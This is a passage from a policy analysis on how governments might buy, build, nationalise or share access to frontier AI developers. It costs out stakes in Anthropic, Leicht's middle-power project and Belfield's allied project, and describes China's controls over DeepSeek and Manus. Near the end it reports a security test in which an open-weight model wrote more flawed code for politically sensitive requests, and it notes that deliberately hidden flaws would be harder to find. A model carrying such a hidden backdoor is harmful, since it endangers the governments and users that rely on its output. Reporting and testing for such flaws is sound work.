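- **Electricity:** about $4 billion, for four years of running at full power and $60 a megawatt-hour.
- **Staff:** about $8 billion, for 500 researchers at $1.9 million a year and 1,500 other people at $400,000.

The total is about $120 billion, and replacing the chips once would add about $70 billion. Even the two together might be too little to keep up with private developers. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of obligations, mostly for computing, by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About 80% of its computing bill in the first half of 2026 went on research and development. At that share, a state developer would need around $360 billion to match Anthropic's research and development alone. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are spending even faster,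 with up to about $740 billion of capital spending planned between them for 2026, Fortune reported in October that year.

The table uses values of $1.25 trillion for OpenAI and $2.0 trillion for Anthropic. It assumes that a buyer of either whole company would pay 25% above the market price, as buyers often do to persuade shareholders to sell.

| Route | Cost to the government |
|---|---|
| Contracts alone | Up to about $8 billion a year |
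| Building | $120–360 billion over about five years |
| 5% stake | $63 billion (OpenAI) or $100 billion (Anthropic) |
| 50% stake | $625 billion or $1.0 trillion |
| Nationalising with full compensation | $1.25 trillion or $2.0 trillion |
| Buying outright | $1.6 trillion or $2.5 trillion |

Buying Anthropic outright would cost about as much as two and a half years of defence spending. If the Treasury borrowed the money at 4.5%, it would pay about $113 billion a year in interest. Anthropic made an operating loss in its latest quarter, so it had no operating profit that could have gone towards that interest.

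These prices exaggerate the difference between buying and building, because a government that buys shares at a fair price can sell them later, whereas chips wear out. But the shares hold their value only if the company stays healthy. If so many researchers left Anthropic that it lost a tenth of its value, the government would lose $200 billion, more than the cost of the modest state developer.

### Costs that come with ownership

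An owner would also take on the developer's running costs. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations total $900.9 billion and run to 2045. Adding them to the price would count them twice, because investors allow for them when they value the shares. But private shareholders can lose only what they invested, whereas a government owner would find it very hard to let Anthropic default on Amazon and Google, so taxpayers would in practice guarantee the whole amount.

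About $70.7 billion of this falls due in the twelve months from 30 September 2026. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would bring in $68 billion over a year, so its revenue must keep growing to cover these bills. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile of what it expects. Growth after a takeover could easily be lower than that. Kahn reports that about 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many customers can leave with little or no notice.

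The reason for the takeover therefore affects the cost. A government that kept selling Claude could use customers' payments to cover most of its computing bill. If it took over Anthropic to keep the models away from everyone else, it would lose that revenue and might have to pay $70 billion a year itself, about 7% of the defence budget.

A government that owned a developer would also have to pay for the next model. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development in the first half of 2026, a rate of nearly $20 billion a year. In the third quarter it bought $5 billion of short-term compute and went from an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter to a loss of $567 million. The government could save money by skipping the next training run, but its best model would soon be out of date. If it had only a contract or a 5% stake, the company would pay these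 bills and the government would bear only part of the cost, through the price of the service or the value of its shares.

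## Choices open to governments outside the United States

The US government has power over the leading AI developers because they are American companies. China has strong developers of its own and wider powers over them. Other governments have no leading developer to buy, nationalise or control, so they have to choose between building one, sharing one and using other countries' models.

### China's power over its developers

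Chinese officials can influence a private developer at almost every stage of its work. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their models before offering them to the Chinese public. The Cairo Review calls the Chinese approach "state steering" and lists other tools, including data rules, government purchasing and partnerships with state-owned companies.

The Chinese state also supplies much of what developers need. Chen (2026) describes in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* how state-backed money has come to dominate the funding of technology start-ups. Local governments rent out computing power, and a national network is meant to pool more of it. Officials share surveillance data with companies that build tools for them, and those companies go on to develop commercial products faster.

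State money doesn't always buy much power, as DeepSeek shows. In May, Fortune (2026) reported that a government chip fund was leading the company's first outside investment round. But in the completed deal, the founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about 20 billion of the 50 billion yuan himself, according to Jiang (2026) in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*. Most other investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, with no votes and a five-year ban on selling, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*.

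The one exception was a state AI fund, which invested directly and got votes. Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* puts the fund's investment at around $150 million. DeepSeek was worth about $59 billion after the deal, so the fund owns roughly a quarter of one percent, too little to outvote anyone. But state investors may gain more influence as DeepSeek needs more money. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions joined a much larger round in October.

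The Chinese government holds golden shares in other technology companies. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats, and a similar body bought 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary in 2023. Both groups build large AI models, but officials seem to have wanted these stakes mainly to supervise news and video. Chinese company law also requires firms to accommodate Communist Party committees. These committees help make major decisions in state-owned companies. Their formal role is weaker in private companies, and there is little public evidence of what they do at AI developers.

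China restricts its AI researchers much more than the United States does. In March 2025, Beijing advised AI executives against travelling to America. By May 2026, people working on important AI projects at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official permission to go abroad, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. Some have had to hand their passports to their employers, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. Both articles rely on Bloomberg's unnamed sources, but part of the policy is public. Investment rules in force since 1 July restrict companies from sending technical staff abroad, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*.

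These limits weaken the researchers' bargaining position, because they can't threaten to leave for California. They can still resign and join another Chinese developer, and a travel ban doesn't make them work harder. The ban may also discourage Chinese researchers abroad from coming home.

Beijing has used similar powers on a company that had already left China. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved from China to Singapore in July 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion that December. Chinese regulators opened a security review in January and in March barred two of the founders from leaving China. In April they ordered Meta to undo the purchase, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026). The law firm O'Melveny (2026) notes that the sale had closed and that Meta had integrated Manus's operations. Gordon (2026) pointed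 out in *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* that it wasn't clear how anyone could reverse that. But the order was a warning to other Chinese founders that moving their company's headquarters would not put it beyond Beijing's reach.

All this gives the Chinese government very strong direction over its developers, but it is less clear whether it also gives control. Liang still seems to decide what DeepSeek works on, and he told investors that he was interested only in making models more intelligent. Beijing could probably take that decision away from him if it wanted to. In 2020 it stopped the share sale of Ant Group, the payments company that Jack Ma founded, and by early 2023 Ma had given up control of the company without any state body having to buy him out.

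Beijing has reasons not to use it. The Cairo Review argues that a nationalised developer could lose its best researchers and fall behind, even if the state supplied plenty of computing power. Milder interference has already caused problems. In 2025 officials reportedly encouraged DeepSeek to train a new model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. The training kept failing, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips.

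The Cairo Review expects Beijing to consider harder measures if a developer became indispensable and resisted guidance, if a model caused a serious security or political incident, or in a crisis over Taiwan. An American breakthrough or a loss of control over computing power could also prompt them. Even then, the Review expects officials to start with tighter licences and direct instructions, which leave a government little need to own the company.

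### What other governments have built

Few other governments have a comparable developer to give orders to, so many have started with computers, data and smaller models. In *The Global Rise of Public AI*, Sitaraman and Parek (2025) studied the efforts of nine governments: China, the United States, the European Union, Britain, Canada, Japan, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Sitaraman and Parek count any government effort to create AI resources, from chips to finished applications, as public AI, and sort these efforts into four approaches. Many countries combine several of them.

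| Approach | What the government does | Examples | What it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourced provision | Pays companies, or accepts their donations | IndiaAI, the US research pilot | Access while the agreements last |
| Networked collaboration | Funds universities and research institutes | Canada, New York State | Computing power and trained people |
| State-corporate fusion | Invests in companies and guides them | China, the United Arab Emirates | Direction, sometimes control |
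| Public options | Builds and runs its own systems | Japan's ABCI computer, the Emirates' Falcon models | Control of systems behind the frontier |

Outsourcing is the quickest approach, but it leaves officials dependent on suppliers and less able to judge what they are buying. Suppliers may also provide old chips, which was a concern in India because its programme favoured the cheapest offers. That programme began with access to more than 18,000 chips from ten bidders and has since grown to more than 38,000, still far fewer than the millions that a leading developer uses.

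Research networks are easy to start because the universities already exist. Canada has used them to train many AI researchers, but when Sitaraman and Parek wrote, its most powerful computer ranked only 150th in the world. Fusion gives a government more influence, but it is hard to copy in a country where the state doesn't already own or guide large companies. It can also be hard to tell whose interests fusion serves. In the United Arab Emirates, for example, the national security adviser, who is the president's brother, chairs the AI company G42.

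Public options give a government the most independence in theory, but so far they have produced small models, often for languages that American companies serve badly. Japan's Fugaku-LLM had 13 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as OpenAI's GPT-3 had four years earlier. Switzerland, which the study doesn't cover, released a fully open public model called Apertus in September 2025. It has 70 billion parameters, a fortieth as many as Moonshot's Kimi K3.

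Even these models often depend on foreign technology. Singapore built its SEA-LION models, which handle Southeast Asian languages, on models from Meta and Google. In late 2025 it also began using Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Britain chose Intel chips for its Dawn supercomputer partly to avoid relying on Nvidia, but its much larger Isambard-AI, which opened in July 2025, runs on more than 5,000 Nvidia chips.

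Sitaraman and Parek make a good case that public programmes build useful skills inside government, and a small model that handles Tamil or Thai well may be worth more to a ministry than a more capable model that doesn't. But none of the programmes outside China and the United States has come close to producing a frontier model. When the US export order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026, no government in the study outside those two countries had its own equivalent to switch to.

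### A frontier developer for the middle powers

Anton Leicht studies how "middle powers", meaning countries with money and talent but no leading developer, should respond to AI. The withdrawal of Fable prompted him to work out what an equivalent would take in *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026). He argues that if frontier models become decisive for military and economic power, and Washington can't be relied on to share them, a country must either own one or be at the mercy of those who do. He has often disputed both assumptions, but thinks the evidence for them is growing.

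No middle power could afford the project alone. Leicht would start with the European Union, Canada and Australia. Britain, Japan and South Korea have more to offer in some ways, but he doubts they could be relied on to join because they depend so heavily on American protection. The members would create a company run by a small group of star researchers, and each government would appoint a senior "czar" to deal with it. The members would put in most of their money at the start, on terms that prevented a country from taking it back if Washington offered it a better deal.

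Leicht estimates the cost at about $500 billion over four years:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 3 million advanced chips and their data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Energy subsidies and other payments to keep voters and industry on side | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Renting computers, and taking over public ones, before the data centres open | $25 billion |
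| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign AI agents | $3 billion |

He admits that his computing figures could be off by a lot. His staff budget is also loose, since he allows $10 billion for 150 senior researchers who, at $5–8 million a year each, would cost less than $5 billion over four years. But $500 billion seems a reasonable order of magnitude, since a US state developer might need $360 billion over five years just to match Anthropic's research computing. Spread over four years, $500 billion would be about half a percent of the partners' combined GDP a year, roughly the share of US GDP spent on the Manhattan Project in its peak years.

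Getting the chips might be harder than getting the money. The project would depend on Nvidia, and the US government could stop the sales with the same export law it used against Fable. Leicht proposes threatening to withhold things that American AI needs, above all the machines for making advanced chips that only the Dutch company ASML can build. He hopes Nvidia would then lobby for the project to protect its own supplies.

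This threat is weaker than it looks because ASML makes the machines' light sources in San Diego, so Washington could retaliate by cutting off parts. European governments would also be antagonising a country that helps defend them. Leicht accepts that the threat is very risky and that the coalition would be using up its strongest leverage.

The project would also start without frontier AI agents of its own to help with research. Anthropic already limits how its best models can be used to develop rival ones, and other companies might do the same. Leicht thinks the project could have a rough model a few months behind the frontier soon after its first data centres opened, and a frontier model within two years of launch. That would be very fast for a new organisation that answers to dozens of governments, and American developers would meanwhile be speeding up.

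If the project worked, the coalition would have real control over a frontier developer, but its members would have to share that control. Leicht doesn't expect the project to happen. He writes that one reader will take his essay as a plan and another as proof that the idea is absurd. He also rejects cheaper versions, because he thinks a developer a few months behind the frontier is useless if Washington withholds the best models and unnecessary if it doesn't.

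This leaves out what happened in June, when Washington cut off access for 18 days. A hospital or bank in that position could use a slightly older model to keep running for a few weeks. Few governments would spend $500 billion to avoid interruptions of that length.

### Buying into a developer

A foreign government with $500 billion might prefer to buy part of an existing developer, but it probably could not buy control of an American one. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign takeovers for threats to national security, and the president can block them. Buyers owned by foreign governments face closer scrutiny. In January 2025 President Biden blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel, although Nippon was a private company from an allied country and steel is less sensitive than frontier AI. President Trump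 later allowed the sale, but only with a golden share for the US government. The US government would probably oppose a foreign state's attempt to buy Anthropic much more firmly.

Even if a foreign government managed to buy an American developer, the purchase would be nearly pointless, because the Commerce Department could use export controls to stop the new owner from moving the model weights abroad.

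The committee also reviews some small stakes in companies with sensitive technology, if they come with a board seat or access to technical secrets. Passive stakes are easier to buy. Singapore's GIC and Abu Dhabi's MGX, both state-owned investors, already hold shares in Anthropic, and since November any government can buy some on Nasdaq. One percent would cost about $20 billion. It would give the buyer no access to Claude and no say over it, but it would pay off if AI moved profits from the buyer's economy to America's, so it may be a sensible investment for a country worried about its tax revenue.

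A smaller developer at home is much easier to buy. Investors valued Mistral, the leading French developer, at €11.7 billion in September 2025, so a majority stake at that price would have cost about €6 billion. Frazier describes how President Macron used the 2025 AI summit in Paris to promote the company and attract investors. If France bought a majority stake, it would control a team that can train large models and a supplier that the US government couldn't easily cut off.

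Buying a stake in Mistral would not get France a frontier model. Leicht says companies such as Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere have come nowhere near the frontier, and he would absorb their staff into the project he proposes but drop their structures and brands. He may be too dismissive of their value as suppliers, since most government work doesn't need the best model. France doesn't need shares to keep Mistral French, because its investment law already lets it block foreign takeovers of AI companies. A stake is worth buying mainly if the government plans to pay for much more computing power.

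### Seizing a local office

Unlike France, Britain has the headquarters of a leading developer. Google DeepMind is based in London, and many of the people who build Gemini work there. Parliament could pass a law transferring the British company to the state, perhaps within days, as it did with Northern Rock.

If the British government nationalised Google DeepMind's London office, Google would still have Gemini. The model's weights and training code sit in Google's data centres around the world, and Google could cut off the office's access within minutes of the announcement. The government would be left with a lease, some local files and several thousand employment contracts, and would have to pay compensation for a business that had lost most of its value when it changed hands.

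The contracts would do little to keep staff who wanted to leave. OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices in London, and Google could offer jobs in California or Zurich. The new state-owned employer might be able to enforce non-compete clauses for some months, but that would only keep people idle. Those who stayed would lack the chips, code and American colleagues they had worked with. DeepMind merged with Google's Californian research group in 2023, so the London staff are only part of the team that makes Gemini.

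At best, officials might secretly obtain a copy of the weights first. Gemini runs on chips that Google designs, so engineers would need time to adapt it to other chips, and the copy would fall behind the best models within months. By then Britain would have had a serious dispute with the United States and frightened away every other foreign developer.

Beijing was able to impose its will on Manus, a company based in Singapore, and on its American owner because the founders were in China and Beijing was willing to stop them from leaving. Britain would be very unlikely to do the same to its own researchers. Beijing was also trying to prevent a sale, which is much easier than keeping a frontier developer running.

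Britain gets more from DeepMind by leaving it in private ownership than it would by seizing it. The country's AI Security Institute relies on the cooperation of several American companies to test their models before release. This cooperation gives Britain early access to the models and occasionally some influence over their safeguards, and seizing DeepMind would end both.

### A shared project with the United States

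Allies might get more secure access by joining an American project. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and the leading Western companies to train frontier models together. It would be organised like the F-35 fighter programme, in which the United States leads and its partners get work and access roughly in line with what they pay.

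Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, ranks an allied project against a purely national one and against leaving development to private companies, using seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five: legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostile races and resistance to misuse. It comes second to a national project on security and last on feasibility. These are his own judgements, and a ranking doesn't show how large the differences are. The last place on feasibility matters most, because the other benefits depend on the project going ahead.

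He sees three advantages for the United States in including allies and companies:

- **Cost.** Governments and private investors would share a bill that could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Resources.** The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea supply essential parts of the chip industry. Britain and Canada have researchers, while France and Scandinavia have power for data centres.
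- **Structure.** Several governments would have to discuss the evidence before a risky step. China might also worry less about a surprise attack, since it would be hard to persuade so many partners to take part in secret.

Including allies would require Washington to share decisions and benefits, and would give spies more opportunities. Belfield proposes to address both problems by keeping the project mostly American. The computers would be in the United States and guarded by US agencies. The US government would make the final decisions, and allies could complain or leave.

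This might persuade Washington, but it makes the project less attractive to everyone else. Allies would have a little influence over the project's direction but no control, and threatening to leave would be weak leverage once their money had paid for data centres in Texas. The United States has excluded partners before. Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, and the United States shut them out after the war. In 2019 it expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying a Russian air-defence system, after Turkey had already paid more than $1 billion.

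Belfield suggests two ways to share a finished model. Users in partner countries could reach it over the internet, but Washington could then cut off their access, as happened with Fable. Or the project could send the weights to licensed organisations in each country, which would run them under inspection, much as power stations receive enriched uranium from a central plant. Allies should insist on the second option. They would still depend on the project for new models, but Washington couldn't immediately shut down their existing services in a dispute.

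Allies have some bargaining power because they help make chips. Belfield thinks they could threaten to build a joint project without the United States, though he considers this very much second best and doubts that East Asian countries would risk losing American protection. Since he wrote, the United States has shown that it will cut off allies along with everyone else. This makes a shared project more attractive to allies, but they have less reason to trust one that Washington runs.

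### Running downloadable models

Any government can already download a very good open-weight model and keep it on its own machines. Once it has the files, no foreign government or company can withdraw them.

The weights are usually free, but a government would have to pay for the hardware to run them. Even at one byte per weight, Kimi K3's weights would fill the memory of about sixteen Nvidia Blackwell chips, and running the model takes more memory still. Enough hardware for a single copy would cost a few million dollars. Serving a whole civil service would take many copies, but the cost would still be tiny compared with Leicht's $500 billion.

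This gives a government secure access to a model four to ten months behind the frontier. The government has complete control over its own copy, including what the model will refuse to do, but no say over the next model.

Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so a government that uses them to escape dependence on Washington takes on some dependence on China. Running a model offline stops it from sending data to its developer, but doesn't remove biases or flaws from training. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek's R1 model on programming tasks. R1's code had serious security flaws 19% of the time for ordinary requests, and 27% of the time when the request mentioned an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an accidental effect of political training. A deliberately hidden flaw would be harder to find.

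Governments can reduce these risks by testing the models, having people check important code, and using Western open models such as Mistral's for the most sensitive work. They have much less control over whether developers keep releasing open models. Chinese developers publish their weights because it suits them, and Beijing, which already restricts their researchers' travel, could tell them to stop. Leicht adds that developers behind the frontier learn partly by studying the best public models, so open models might fall further behind if American companies stopped making their best models public.

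For now, American policy is making Chinese models more attractive. The Cairo Review argues that each unexplained restriction on a US model gives foreign governments and companies another reason to choose one that Washington can't interrupt. For a country that can't afford a frontier developer, the most practical arrangement is probably to buy the best American models for everyday use and keep a tested open-weight model ready on its own computers. A government that had done this before June 2026 could have kept essential services running while Fable was unavailable.
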